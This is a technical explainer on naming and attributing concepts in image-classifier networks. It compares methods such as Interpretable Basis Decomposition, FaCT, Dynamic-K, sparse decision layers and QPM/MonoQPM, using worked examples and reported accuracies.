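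Passing is a minimum requirement. It shows that IoU ranks labels sensibly, but the top-ranked label may still be a poor one. In a further test on units with known meanings, such as the output units of a classifier, correlation separated right labels from wrong ones better than IoU did (0.88 against 0.81, where 1 is perfect). This is probably because IoU treats all activations above the cutoff as equal, while correlation uses their sizes. Those sizes also determine a unit's contribution, so correlation may be the better choice for naming units in an explanation.

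### Why a unit may have no good name

A polysemantic unit, such as one that responds to both wheels and clock faces, has no single right label. If the unit is active exactly where wheels and clock faces appear, and the two cover equal areas, the best available label, "wheel", gets an IoU of 0.5. Most units score far lower, but the label is still wrong for every picture of a clock. Some methods retrain the network to separate the mixed concepts, while others look for concepts in combinations of units.

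The second approach works if several mixed units share one concept. Suppose unit 1 outputs 1 for wheels and faces, and unit 2 outputs 1 for wheels and trees. Neither unit alone can distinguish wheels from its other concept, but their sum can, because it is 2 for a wheel and only 1 for a face or a tree. The weights in this sum, 1 and 1, form a concept direction. A layer with 512 units has infinitely many directions, compared with at most 512 single-unit labels, and it is difficult to find the directions that correspond to concepts.

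### Interpretable Basis Decomposition

In *Interpretable Basis Decomposition*, Zhou and colleagues leave the network unchanged and divide each class's weights among concept directions. They learn the directions from about 30,000 Broden images, covering 660 objects and parts. For each concept, they train a small classifier that takes the activations of all units at one position in the last feature maps and estimates the probability that the concept is present at that position. The classifier has one weight per unit. Centring these weights and scaling them to length 1 gives the concept's direction *q<sub>i</sub>*.

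Next comes the class. Write *w<sub>c</sub>* for the list of the class's weights and *a* for the list of pooled activations, so that the class score is *w<sub>c</sub>* · *a* + *b<sub>c</sub>*. The method approximates the class weights by a sum of concept directions:

*w<sub>c</sub>* = β<sub>1</sub> *q*<sub>1</sub> + β<sub>2</sub> *q*<sub>2</sub> + … + β<sub>n</sub> *q<sub>n</sub>* + *r*

Here *r* is whatever the concepts fail to reproduce. The method starts with no concepts and adds one at a time, always the one that shortens *r* most once all the coefficients have been refitted. Every coefficient β<sub>i</sub> must be positive, because "not a hedge" is harder to understand than "hedge". Multiplying both sides by the activations gives the explanation:

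*s<sub>c</sub>* = β<sub>1</sub> (*q*<sub>1</sub> · *a*) + … + β<sub>n</sub> (*q<sub>n</sub>* · *a*) + *r* · *a* + *b<sub>c</sub>*

Each of the first *n* terms is the contribution of one concept, and *r* · *a* is the residual. Take a class with weights 2, 1 and 1 on three units, and two candidate concepts, "hedge" with direction (0.8, 0.6, 0) and "flower" with direction (0, 0, 1). (The example leaves out the centring and the bias.) The method picks "hedge" first, with a coefficient of 2.2, and then "flower", with a coefficient of 1. The leftover weights are 0.24, −0.32 and 0. Two images then get these explanations:

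| Activations | Hedge | Flower | Residual | Class score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 0, 1 | 8.8 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 11.0 |
| 0, 5, 1 | 6.6 | 1.0 | −1.6 | 6.0 |

The fit to the class weights is the same in both rows, but the residual is 11% of the first score and −27% of the second. A negative residual means that the contributions of the named concepts add up to more than the whole score. A concept's contribution can also be negative, even though the coefficients are positive, because a concept direction may have negative entries.

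The same algebra applies to labelled units. If each direction is a single unit, the concepts reproduce the class weights exactly and leave no residual, so anything the labels don't describe is hidden inside the units' terms. Concept directions have better evidence for their names, and more of what they leave unexplained appears separately in the residual.

### The topiary garden and its residual

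For the picture that the network labelled "topiary garden", the explanation lists seven concepts:

| Concept | Share |
|---|---|
| Hedge | 21.0% |
| Palm | 7.6% |
| Tail | 6.6% |
| Brush | 5.7% |
| Sculpture | 5.2% |
| Sheep | 4.5% |
| Flower | 3.4% |
| Residual | 46.0% |

The seven concepts together supply 54% of the evidence. "Hedge" and "sculpture" are expected in a topiary garden. "Tail" and "sheep" make sense if the bushes are shaped like animals, but they could also be false alarms. Hedges are the largest named part of the evidence, but the unnamed residual, at 46%, is more than twice as large.

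This is also a fairly favourable case. For a ResNet-50 trained on places, Zhou and colleagues report a mean residual of 65.9%. They give two reasons for large residuals: the dictionary may lack a concept that the network uses, or the network may use visual features that correspond to no human concept, in which case a larger dictionary would not help. A third reason is that the method uses only a small number of concepts and never gives one a negative coefficient.

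However, a small residual would not prove that the concepts are right. ResNet-18 has 512 units in its last hidden layer, so any 512 independent directions, even random ones with arbitrary names, can reproduce any class weights exactly if their coefficients may have either sign. The residual is informative only because the method is restricted to few concepts and positive coefficients.

The named terms also depend on how well the concept classifiers work. VGG16 recognised a crosswalk partly through "airplane" and a market partly through "sofa", and Zhou and colleagues suggest that the network may have been right for the wrong reasons. But its concept classifiers had a mean average precision of only 0.69, compared with 0.80 for ResNet-50, so the "airplane" direction may have picked up something else in the street. ResNet-18 classified a picture of a table covered with playing cards as an art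 school, with "hand", "paper" and "drawing" as the main concepts, while VGG16 classified it as a cafeteria, with "table", "chair" and "map". The picture contained no drawings or maps, so some of these names describe what the cards resembled.

Single class scores are ambiguous here too, because a shift shared by all classes changes *w<sub>c</sub>* and may lead the method to choose different concepts. Fitting the difference between two classes' weights avoids this problem, but subtracting two finished explanations does not, because each has its own concepts and residual.

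### FaCT

*FaCT* (Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) removes the residual by changing the network. Its model combines special layers with a sparse autoencoder through which all the information must pass.

The layers come from B-cos networks. Instead of adding a bias and applying ReLU, a B-cos layer scales each unit's weights *w* to length 1 and multiplies the weighted sum by a measure of how closely the input *x* is aligned with the weights:

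output = (*w* · *x*) × |cos(*w*, *x*)|<sup>*B*−1</sup>

Suppose *B* is 2, the weights are 0.8 and 0.6, and the inputs are 3 and 4. The weighted sum is 4.8 and the cosine is 0.96, so the output is about 4.6. For these inputs, the layer acts exactly like a linear layer with weights 0.96 times as large, and each input contributes about 2.3 to the output. For the inputs 5 and 0, the cosine is 0.8, so the weights are scaled by 0.8 instead. The layer is therefore a linear map whose weights depend on the input. A stack of such layers is also an input-dependent linear map, equal to the product of the individual maps, and it has no bias to account for.

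The autoencoder sits between two of these layers. At each position, its encoder turns the activations into a long list of concept activations, sets the negative ones to zero and keeps only the largest few. In the last block of ResNet-50, it keeps 16 out of 16,384. The later layers receive only the decoder's reconstruction, so everything that reaches the class score must pass through the concepts.

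The encoder has no bias either. ReLU multiplies each number by 1 or 0, and keeping the largest few does the same, so both steps are also linear once the input is fixed. This gives two exact sums:

- concept activation = sum of the contributions of all pixels
- class score = sum of the contributions of all concepts

In a picture of a school bus, an early-layer concept for the colour yellow contributes 4.3% of the class score. The same calculation also works between layers. An early concept for curves contributes 2.9% of the activation of a later concept for wheels.

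As in other nonlinear layers, these contributions do not measure the effect of removing a part. In the small example, the second input contributes 2.3, but setting it to zero lowers the output by 2.7, from 4.6 to 1.9, because the cosine also changes.

On ImageNet, putting the autoencoder into a trained B-cos network lowered accuracy only slightly, by less than three percentage points for every layer and design that Parchami-Araghi and colleagues report. The residual in effect becomes this loss of accuracy, because the autoencoder reconstructs the activations imperfectly and the part it misses is left out of both the network and the explanation. The sums are therefore exact for FaCT, but they do not explain the original network without the autoencoder, or an ordinary ResNet-50.

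In early layers, Parchami-Araghi and colleagues found a few concepts that were active on every image. They think these concepts represent average features, which the autoencoder needs for reconstruction and would otherwise store in a bias.

### How consistent FaCT's concepts are

FaCT learns its concepts without labels, and existing part annotations don't cover some of them, such as a ship's mast or the white stripe on a dog's face. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues therefore score a concept's consistency using DINOv2, a separate image model trained without labels, which produces similar features for parts of images that look alike. For each image that activates the concept, they average DINOv2's features over the pixels, giving more weight to those that contributed more to the activation. They then calculate how similar these averages are across images and subtract the similarity expected from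 random regions.

In the last block of ResNet-50, FaCT's concepts scored 0.37 on average for consistency, and the plain channels of the B-cos network scored 0.09. In an intermediate layer of DenseNet-121, another convolutional network, the scores were 0.39 and 0.11. Random regions would score zero, so single channels were only slightly more consistent than chance.

Part of the gap probably comes from sparsity. The test uses the top 5% of the images that activate each concept. That is about 2,500 images for a channel that is active on nearly all of the 50,000 test images, but may be only a few dozen for a rare concept. The larger set is likely to be more varied. Sparsity is also an advantage for explanations, because a concept that is active on few images is easier to describe. The score does not measure whether a particular name is right.

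Naming the concepts is still a separate step in FaCT. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues examined a basketball picture that the model had classified as volleyball. Four concepts supported both classes, which the researchers describe as a ball, jerseys, a person in a sports shirt and limbs. An automatic naming tool suggested three names for each concept, and the researchers picked the best ones, which were "balls", "jerseys", "rugby" and "flexible". The shared concepts help explain the confusion, but a reader who saw only "flexible" would not learn much. The researchers also note that a faithful explanation need not be interpretable, and that some of their concepts had no clear meaning.

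The dictionary also depends on the training run. Autoencoders trained on the same layer with different limits on the number of active concepts learned dictionaries with similarity scores of 0.76 in an early layer and 0.70 in a late one (1 means identical). Two equally exact explanations of the same picture may therefore use partly different concepts.

### Encoding-decoding direction pairs

Doumanoglou and colleagues argue that each concept needs two directions. The encoding direction is what the network adds to the activations when the concept is present. The decoding direction is the set of weights used to measure how much of the concept is present. The two differ whenever the encoding directions of different concepts overlap.

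Suppose "boat" has the encoding direction (1, 0) and "water" has (0.6, 0.8), which are the amounts each concept adds to the activations of two units. An image with boat at strength 2 and water at strength 1 has activations (2.6, 0.8). The dot product of these activations with boat's encoding direction is 2.6, which is too high because water also activates the first unit. Boat's decoding direction, (1, −0.75), cancels the water and gives 2. Water's decoding direction, (0, 1.25), gives 1. If a class has weights (1, 0.5), its score is 3. A concept's contribution to that score is its strength times the dot product of the class weights and its encoding direction. This dot product is 1 for both concepts, so boat contributes 2 and water contributes 1, which add up to the score.

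Zhou and colleagues divide the class weights among concepts, whereas this method divides the activations. It learns both directions from unlabelled images:

- It groups activations into clusters so that each position belongs to very few of them. The weights that decide membership of a cluster are the decoding direction.
- Among the positions in a cluster, it measures how the activations change as the decoded amount rises. This gives the encoding direction.
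- It pushes each decoding direction to ignore the encoding directions of the other concepts.
- It shifts the activations to a point where every concept detector is undecided, and adjusts the directions so that the network's prediction becomes as uncertain as possible there. The purpose is to favour concepts that the network actually uses.

Network Dissection then supplies the names. To explain a prediction, the method uses the undecided point as its baseline and splits the difference between the two class scores into four parts: the contribution of the concepts in the image, minus that of the concepts in the baseline, plus a correction for imperfect learning and a residual.

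For a picture that ResNet-18 correctly classified as a baseball field, the class score was 19.7, the baseline's score was close to zero and the residual was 0.28. This residual is about 1.4% of the score, compared with 46% for the topiary garden, but the two residuals measure different things. For the baseball field, the method moves from the image to the baseline using only its own encoding directions, so their contributions cover that whole step by construction. The residual is the small mismatch between two versions of the baseline. It would stay small even if the directions' names were poor, and 105 of the network's 512 directions did not reach the minimum IoU of 0.04.

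An advantage of this baseline is that absent concepts can count as evidence. The concepts that contributed most to the "baseball field" score included the presence of a batter's box and a baseball stadium, and the absence of a train and a forest road. A plain unit contribution cannot represent absence as evidence, because a unit with zero activation contributes zero. However, the correction reversed the sign of several contributions, including that of "train". Before the correction, the train concept differed only slightly between the picture and the baseline, so its high rank is due more to imperfect learning than to the picture.

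### Units or directions

Each approach gains something by making an assumption that the others avoid:

| Approach | Gain | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Named units | An exact sum for the original network, with no further training | Each important unit detects one concept that has a name |
| Basis decomposition | Names backed by labelled examples, and a residual that readers can see | The dictionary contains the concepts that the network uses |
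| FaCT | Exact sums from pixels to concepts and from concepts to the score | A modified network is acceptable, and its sparse dictionary entries have clear meanings |
| Direction pairs | Directions found without labels, with absent concepts included | Concepts add up linearly, and the undecided point is a sensible baseline |

Doumanoglou and colleagues provide the most direct comparison between units and directions, using the last convolutional layer of ResNet-18. They include principal components, which are the directions along which activations vary most, and supervised classifiers trained as in basis decomposition:

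| Detectors | Active positions that show the concept | Positions with the concept that are active | Average IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single channels | 69% | 20% | 0.07 |
| Principal components | 25% | 14% | 0.04 |
| Direction pairs | 81% | 20% | 0.10 |
| Supervised classifiers | 84% | 60% | 0.20 |

Single channels matched human concepts much better than principal components did. This supports the view that channels are natural parts of the network and shows that directions are not automatically easier to interpret. Still, both methods that search for meaningful directions, the supervised classifiers and the direction pairs, did better than channels. The classifiers had an advantage because they learned from the same kind of labels that the test uses, but the direction pairs were learned without labels.

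The size of the improvement depends on the network. In a ResNet-50 trained on short videos, the share of active positions that showed the right concept rose from 47% for channels to 72% for direction pairs. In VGG16, it rose only from 58% to 62%, and a gain that small may not justify giving up the simpler sum over units.

Clearer directions may also matter less to the network's predictions. Doumanoglou and colleagues moved activations along each direction and recorded how consistently the probability of each class rose or fell. On ResNet-18, principal components had the highest average influence (0.74), followed by channels (0.69) and direction pairs (0.63). On VGG16, direction pairs had the highest (0.90), followed by channels (0.87) and principal components (0.86). The measure ignores how much a probability changes, so a direction that slightly affects every class scores higher than one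 that strongly affects two or three. A low score is therefore weak evidence that a concept doesn't explain those two or three classes.

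## Training networks to use few units per class

Ordinary training doesn't push a class's weights to be exactly zero, so a list of the largest contributions leaves out many small ones. Several methods change the training, or only the decision layer, so that a few units supply most of each class score.

### Dynamic-K

Sun and colleagues took their idea from capsule networks, a design in which each unit passes its output on to only a few units in the next layer. Capsule networks find these routes by repeated calculation, which is slow on large datasets. Sun and colleagues' method, Dynamic-K, uses a simple selection instead. For each image and each class, it multiplies every activation by its weight, keeps the *K* largest products and adds up only those:

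*s<sub>c</sub>* = max Σ<sub>k</sub> *r<sub>k,c</sub>* *w<sub>k,c</sub>* *a<sub>k</sub>*, where each *r<sub>k,c</sub>* is 0 or 1 and at most *K* of them are 1

A weight outside the selection has no effect on the score, so its gradient is zero and the image does not change it. Suppose *K* is 2 and the correct class is A:

| Unit | Activation | Weight for A | Product | Weight for B | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
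| 1 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 0.9 | 1.8 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 0.8 | 1.2 | −0.2 | −0.3 |
| 3 | 1.0 | −0.4 | −0.4 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 4 | 3.0 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

An ordinary decision layer would give A a score of 3.1 and B a score of 2.4. Dynamic-K adds only the contributions of units 1 and 2 for A, which total 3.2, and those of units 1 and 3 for B, which total 2.4. Softmax turns these scores into a probability of 0.69 for A, so the error is 0.31. With a learning rate of 0.1, A's weight for unit 1 rises by 0.1 × 0.31 × 2.0 = 0.062, and its weight for unit 2 rises by 0.047. B's weights for units 1 and 3 fall by 0.062 and 0.031. The other four weights get no gradient.

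Weight decay still shrinks the weights that are not selected. With the learning rate, momentum and weight decay that Sun and colleagues used for Places365 (the 365 kinds of place), a weight that is never selected halves about once per pass through the training images. This probably explains most of the sparsity they observed. With *K* = 5, about 99% of the connections between units and classes ended up below 0.001 in absolute value, leaving about five larger connections per class. Most classes therefore seem to depend on the same few units across images, even though the selection is made separately for each image. If a class had relied on different units in different images, many more of its weights would have stayed large.

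The restriction cost almost no accuracy unless *K* was 1:

| Network | Places365, first guess correct | Places365, correct class in top five | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 53.69% | 83.78% | 95.10% |
| *K* = 1 | 27.83% | 57.56% | 95.02% |
| *K* = 5 | 53.60% | 84.15% | 95.12% |
| *K* = 25 | 53.87% | 84.25% | 95.04% |
| *K* = 100 | 53.81% | 83.92% | 95.12% |

On CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, one unit per class was enough. On Places365, the layer also has more units than there are classes, so each class could have had its own unit. The failure at *K* = 1 is therefore more likely due to the difficulty of training through one connection at a time than to a shortage of units. The differences between the other settings are too small to interpret, since the table gives one figure per setting and no spread over repeated runs. A ResNet-50 with *K* = 25 also matched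 its ordinary version (55.00% against 54.74%).

Sun and colleagues also prove that a related algorithm converges as fast as ordinary training. This algorithm updates randomly chosen weights, favouring those to which the loss is most sensitive. The theorem is about speed, so the evidence that accuracy is preserved comes from the table.

### What top-K selection leaves out

Selecting the largest products discards negative evidence. In the example, unit 3's product for A is −0.4, but it is never included in A's score. Under the current formula, a larger *K* would not change this, because the maximum is always higher without that product. Evidence can therefore count against a class only by raising another class's score.

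For Sun and colleagues this is partly an advantage. In their toy network, ordinary training gave "laptop" a negative weight for screens. With Dynamic-K the classes become:

- TV = 0.5 × screen + 0.5 × remote control
- laptop = 0.5 × keyboard + 0.5 × screen

These weights are closer to how a person would describe the two objects. A laptop with its keyboard hidden now scores 0.5 for both classes, so the network no longer confidently mistakes it for a TV, but it can't tell the two apart. If the absence of something, or the presence of parts typical of another class, is good evidence against a class, the network has to learn a separate positive unit for that evidence.

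Smaller values of *K* also gave higher Network Dissection scores, both on average over the 512 units and among the 100 best-labelled ones. Sun and colleagues conclude that the method makes units more specific to concepts. For the class "canal/natural", the units with large weights had the labels "water", "dam", "castle" and "sea", which describe such a place. But the strongest unit for "airplane cabin" had the label "airplane cabin", with an IoU of 0.22. The label set includes whole scenes, so a unit that has learned to recognise one class can get a good label score. The label of such a unit explains very little about the prediction because it only repeats the predicted class.

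### Sparse decision layers on frozen features

An older way to get few connections is L1 regularisation, which penalises weights during training in proportion to their absolute size. Sun and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 with an L1 penalty on its last layer and found that layer's weights much less sparse than Dynamic-K's. They report this comparison only on CIFAR-10. Sparsity also depends on the strength of the penalty, so one L1 network is weak evidence that Dynamic-K is better.

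The method in *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks* leaves the trained network as it is and fits a new decision layer to its last hidden units. It uses the elastic net, a standard statistical technique that combines an L1 penalty with a penalty on squared weights. For predicting a number *y* from activations *a*, the elastic net minimises

(1/2*N*) Σ<sub>i</sub> (*y<sub>i</sub>* − *b* − Σ<sub>k</sub> *w<sub>k</sub>* *a<sub>i,k</sub>*)² + λ [ α Σ<sub>k</sub> |*w<sub>k</sub>*| + ((1 − α)/2) Σ<sub>k</sub> *w<sub>k</sub>*² ]

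where *i* runs over *N* images, λ is the strength of the penalty and α sets the mix. For classes, a classification loss takes the place of the squared error.

An example with three units shows why the L1 part produces zeros. The units are uncorrelated with each other, they and the target are scaled to the same variance, and their correlations with the target are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1. Without a penalty, the best weights equal these correlations. With λ = 0.2 and only the L1 part, each weight moves 0.2 towards zero, or becomes zero if it is closer than that, which gives 0.3, 0.1 and 0. With only the squared part, each weight is divided by 1.2, which gives 0.42, 0.25 and 0.08, so all three stay above zero.

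Starting with a very strong penalty and relaxing it step by step gives a series of layers, from one with no connections to a dense one. The researchers kept the sparsest layer whose accuracy was within 5% of the best on held-out images. They then measured what the ten units with the largest weights could do on their own, and what all the other units could do without them. (Places-10 has ten of the Places365 classes.)

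| Decision layer | All units | Top ten only | All others |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, dense | 74.0% | 58.5% | 55.2% |
| ImageNet, sparse | 72.2% | 69.8% | 10.8% |
| Places-10, dense | 83.3% | 83.6% | 81.2% |
| Places-10, sparse | 77.4% | 77.4% | 10.0% |

On ImageNet, the top ten units summarize the sparse layer much better than the dense one. On Places-10, the dense layer lost no accuracy when it used only its top ten units, and it was then six points more accurate than the sparse layer. However, it did almost as well without those ten. They are enough to make the predictions, but listing them would still give a false impression of what the network depends on. Without its top ten units, the sparse layer's accuracy fell to 10%, the same as guessing.

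Fitting a layer to frozen units works less well at five connections per class. *QPM* (Norrenbrock, Kaiser and colleagues, 2025) reports that ImageNet accuracy dropped to 58.0%, from 76.1% for the dense ResNet-50. However, with another widely used set of trained weights for the same network, a sparse layer reached 66% with only 1.1 connections per class. The units in that network were already close to being detectors for single classes. A very short list of units may therefore mean that the hidden layers have done the classifying and left the decision layer little to combine.

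### The Bayesian non-negative decision layer

Hu, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Uncertainty Estimation and Interpretability via Bayesian Non-negative Decision Layer*, use a layer that treats each activation and each weight as a random quantity that is never negative. A small network computes the distribution of each activation from the image, and training fits a distribution for each weight. Drawing several samples from these distributions shows how uncertain the prediction is.

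Training discourages the weights from moving far from a starting distribution with density *e*<sup>−*w*</sup>. The negative logarithm of this density is *w*, so the effect resembles an L1 penalty. The layer produces exact zeros by subtracting a constant from the parameter that sets each weight's size and replacing negative results with zero. With a constant of 0.05, a parameter of 0.04 becomes 0 and one of 0.30 becomes 0.25. A larger constant sets more weights to zero.

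Ruling out negative weights is only a small restriction. Subtracting each unit's smallest weight from its weights for all classes makes any ordinary decision layer non-negative, and the probabilities stay the same because every class score shifts by the same amount. The main restriction is that most of the weights must also be zero.

On frozen features, Hu and colleagues' method was generally more accurate than the elastic net at the same sparsity. It reached 75.7% accuracy on ImageNet with 0.24% of the weights above zero. If the layer has 2,048 units, as in an ordinary ResNet-50, that is about five weights per class. The elastic net reached only 58.0% with that many.

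The comparison is not quite fair, though, because the elastic net has to use the original units, while the small network in Hu and colleagues' layer can first recombine them into new ones. That network could in principle compute the class scores itself and leave one weight per class, so the low count doesn't show that the new units are concepts. In a further test, each new unit carried more unique information than the units of an ordinary ResNet-50 did. Units for separate concepts should have this property, but so would detectors for separate classes.

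When Hu and colleagues trained whole networks with the new layer, ImageNet accuracy rose from 75.3% to 77.0%. A network can evidently have sparse, non-negative weights and still be highly accurate, but the gain may come from the random sampling during training.

### QPM

If a network has more units than classes, limiting the connections per class can turn units into class detectors. The Quadratic Programming Enhanced Model, or QPM, therefore also limits the total number of units. It typically has 50 units and connects each class to exactly five of them with weight 1. The other weights are 0 and there are no biases, so a class score is the sum of five activations, each of which is its unit's contribution.

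Norrenbrock and colleagues start from a dense network. For the smaller datasets, they train this network with an extra loss that encourages units to respond to different places in the image. They then use an optimisation program to choose the 50 units and assign them to classes. Finally, they fix the assignment and train the rest of the network further, so that each unit adapts to its assigned classes.

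The second step maximises

Σ<sub>c</sub> Σ<sub>k</sub> *A<sub>c,k</sub>* *w<sub>c,k</sub>* *s<sub>k</sub>* − Σ<sub>k</sub> Σ<sub>j</sub> *R<sub>k,j</sub>* *s<sub>k</sub>* *s<sub>j</sub>* + Σ<sub>k</sub> *b<sub>k</sub>* *s<sub>k</sub>*

Here *s<sub>k</sub>* is 1 if the program selects unit *k*, and *w<sub>c,k</sub>* is 1 if it assigns the unit to class *c*. *A<sub>c,k</sub>* is the correlation between the unit's activation and the class label over the training images. *R<sub>k,j</sub>* penalises choosing two units that correlate with the same classes, and *b<sub>k</sub>* rewards units that are active in a small area. No two classes may have the same set of units.

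For a small case, suppose the program must choose three of four units and give two to each of two similar birds:

| Unit | Correlation with bird X | Correlation with bird Y |
|---|---|---|
| Red eye | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| Black body | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Black wing | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| Glossy breast | 0.10 | 0.50 |

Choosing units by correlation alone gives X the red eye and black body, and Y the black body and black wing, for a total of 2.38. But the body and wing units are near duplicates, so a large enough penalty rules out choosing both. The best remaining choice replaces Y's black wing with the glossy breast, for a total of 2.30. The two birds still share the black body, and each has one unit the other lacks.

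Classes that share four of their five units are easy to compare, because the shared activations cancel exactly in the difference between their scores. One network trained by Norrenbrock and colleagues distinguishes a Rottweiler from a Doberman only by the head, and it confused the two breeds in pictures where the head was hidden or at an awkward angle.

Adding the same number to a unit's weight for every class changes the unit's contributions but not the probabilities. Fixing the weights at 0 or 1 also mostly prevents such shifts, because they would produce other values unless the unit's weights were all 0 or all 1.

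The networks were nearly as accurate as dense ones. CUB is the bird dataset, and Stanford Cars has 196 models of car. *Take 5* is the earlier method with five units per class and 50 in all:

| ResNet-50 with | CUB | Stanford Cars | ImageNet | Units in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense layer | 86.6% | 92.1% | 76.1% | 2,048 |
| Elastic net, about five per class | 78.0% | 86.8% | 58.0% | 807–1,627 |
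| *Take 5* | 84.5% | 91.1% | 72.7% | 50 |
| QPM | 85.1% | 91.8% | 74.2% | 50 |

*Take 5* also chooses its units with an elastic net, but then trains the network further. This further training seems to account for most of the improvement over frozen units, about 15 points on ImageNet. The optimisation program adds another 1.5 points there and less on the other two datasets. The program's main benefit may be its simple 0-or-1 weights rather than higher accuracy.

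The program solves a slightly relaxed version of the problem. It usually took under four hours to run on the smaller datasets and about 11 hours on ImageNet. Giving every class exactly five units, instead of five on average, raised accuracy on CUB from 84.3% to 85.1%, but made little difference on cars.

### DINO-QPM

*DINO-QPM* (Zimmermann, Norrenbrock and Rosenhahn, 2026) applies the same procedure without retraining a large network. It keeps DINOv2 frozen and trains a small network that turns DINOv2's features for each image patch into new units. Averaging over the patches gives one activation per unit, and QPM then selects 50 units and assigns five to each class. An epoch of training took 6 seconds, compared with 40 seconds for a ResNet-50.

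DINO-QPM reached 88.3% accuracy on CUB and 94.0% on Stanford Cars. A dense linear classifier on DINOv2's summary of the whole image reached 87.9% and 91.7%, although Zimmermann and colleagues note that this classifier would do better under the original DINOv2 paper's evaluation scheme. A version of DINO-QPM with 40 units and four per class was as accurate as the one with 50 units and five per class.

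The dense version of the same patch-based model reached 78.1% accuracy on CUB, ten points lower than the sparse one. The gap cannot be credited to sparse connections alone, because the later training also penalises activity across the feature maps. Accuracy rose with the strength of that penalty, probably because it suppresses responses to the background. In the dense version, 33% of the evidence for the predicted class lay on or right next to the bird, compared with 95% in DINO-QPM.

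Accuracy also depends on the frozen model. It fell to 86.5% with a larger DINOv2 and was only 37.1% with the original DINO. Zimmermann and colleagues suspect that the patch features of these two models contain too little information about the whole image. The original DINO's low accuracy is also partly due to weak features, since even a dense linear classifier does poorly on them.

### When one unit serves many classes

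The main objection to limiting the number of units is that each has to serve more classes. A simple count shows how much the methods differ:

| Network | Classes | Units | Units per class | Average classes per unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamic-K on Places365 | 365 | 512 | about 5 | 3.6 |
| Elastic net on ImageNet | 1,000 | 2,048 | about 20 | 10 |
| QPM on CUB | 200 | 50 | 5 | 20 |
| QPM on ImageNet | 1,000 | 50 | 5 | 100 |

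The greater risk with Dynamic-K is that a unit becomes a detector for one class. With QPM on ImageNet, a unit contributes to the scores of 100 classes on average, and there may be no visual property that matters equally to all of them. The unit may then respond to different things in birds, furniture and vehicles.

Norrenbrock and colleagues check that units are general by finding the class on which each unit is most active and measuring the share of its total activation that falls on other classes. On ImageNet this share averaged 99.1%. But a unit that spreads its activity evenly over 100 classes scores 99% whether it responds to one property they all share or to several unrelated properties, so the measure can rule out class detectors but not polysemantic units.

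One unit in a network trained on CUB was polysemantic. It helped separate the bronzed cowbird, which has a red eye, from the similar shiny cowbird. Between these two species, the unit's activation was higher by almost four times its mean when the red eye was present. Over the whole dataset, this link largely disappeared because the unit also responded to other things in less similar birds. The label "red eye" is therefore accurate only when the choice is between these two cowbirds.

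Softmax helps to explain why training does not eliminate this. Suppose the correct class scores 10, two rivals score 8 and 1, and a unit wrongly adds 2 to one rival. If it adds 2 to the rival with 8, the correct class's probability falls from 0.88 to 0.50, and training will correct the unit strongly. If it adds 2 to the rival with 1, the probability falls by less than 0.001. A unit can therefore have several meanings with little effect on the loss, as long as the classes involved are rarely plausible for the same image.

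### MonoQPM

Norrenbrock, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *MonoQPM*, split such units after training, without changing the network's hidden layers. For each unit, they take the correctly classified training images of the classes it serves and proceed as follows:

1. For each channel in the earlier layers, up to an automatically chosen depth, they record the fraction of positions where the ReLU lets a signal through.
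2. They reduce this long list to a single number per image, chosen to separate the unit's classes as well as possible.
3. They fit one or more bell curves to these numbers. A statistical criterion that rewards a close fit and penalises extra curves determines how many to keep, and each curve stands for one concept.
4. They assign each class to the concepts that its images fit. With two concepts, a class needs an average probability of at least 25% for a concept.

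One unit in a bird-classification network split into two concepts, one for white seabirds and one for sparrows. The parakeet auklet class matched the first at 66% and the second at 34%, so it received both.

On a new image, the method uses the class scores to decide which concept is present. It keeps a unit's activation only for concepts assigned to the highest-scoring class among those the unit serves. For example, if a unit that serves gulls and sparrows has activation 3.0 and a gull class scores highest, the gull concept keeps the 3.0 and the sparrow concept gets the unit's value for detecting nothing. The winning class keeps its whole score, so the prediction never changes. But because the method does not check the image separately for the concept, the explanation will name the gull concept if the network mistakes a sparrow for a gull.

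Norrenbrock and colleagues tested the splits against a known answer by training networks on CUB and Stanford Cars together. Birds and cars should share no concept except perhaps colour, but with 50 units for 396 classes, the networks used many units for both. Among pairs of classes that shared a unit, 62% came from the same dataset, not far above the 50% expected by chance. After the split, 100% of pairs that shared a concept came from the same dataset, as they did for two other convolutional networks. A simpler method, which groups classes by their weights in the dense network, reached 93% with two concepts per unit.

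This is clear evidence that the original units mixed unrelated classes and that MonoQPM can separate them. However, birds and cars differ in almost every way, and MonoQPM compares activity over the whole image, not only where the unit responded. It could therefore separate two groups of birds that look different overall even if the unit responded to the eye in both. Norrenbrock and colleagues acknowledge this ambiguity for a unit they split between white water birds and flycatcher-like birds, and say that looking at pictures cannot resolve it.

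They therefore also measure whether splitting makes the network more useful. Conformal prediction gives a set of classes for each image and guarantees that these sets contain the right class at a chosen rate. The version they emphasise adds classes from most to least probable until their total probability passes a cutoff chosen on held-out images. Suppose the cutoff is 0.95 and the three most probable classes add up to 0.96. If false activations move 5% of the probability to a hundred unlikely classes, the top three fall to 0.91, and the set may need dozens more classes to reach the cutoff. Removing false activations should therefore make the sets smaller.

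On ImageNet, when the sets contained the right class 88% of the time, MonoQPM's sets were 66% as large as the unsplit network's. Sharpening or softening all the probabilities does not explain this kind of gain. On CUB, such rescaling improved one way of building the sets and made another worse, while splitting the units improved both.

MonoQPM's improvement on ImageNet was uneven. It reduced a summary measure of set size over all rates from 20.5 to 16.5 for the version described here, but only from 9.7 to 9.3 for a version that is less sensitive to small probabilities. The dense network was far better on both, at 5.5 and 2.2. Part of the gain may come from lowering the scores of classes unlike the predicted one, which would help even if the groups were not true concepts. The simpler grouping method reduced the first figure to 17.0, nearly as much as MonoQPM, but slightly raised the second.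 MonoQPM's results were also mixed on a transformer that does not use ReLU.

MonoQPM found more than two concepts per unit on average in every setting that Norrenbrock and colleagues tried on four smaller datasets, including those with more units or fewer units per class. Units that served more classes generally split into more concepts. Using fewer units therefore seems to make the problem worse, but is probably not the only cause.

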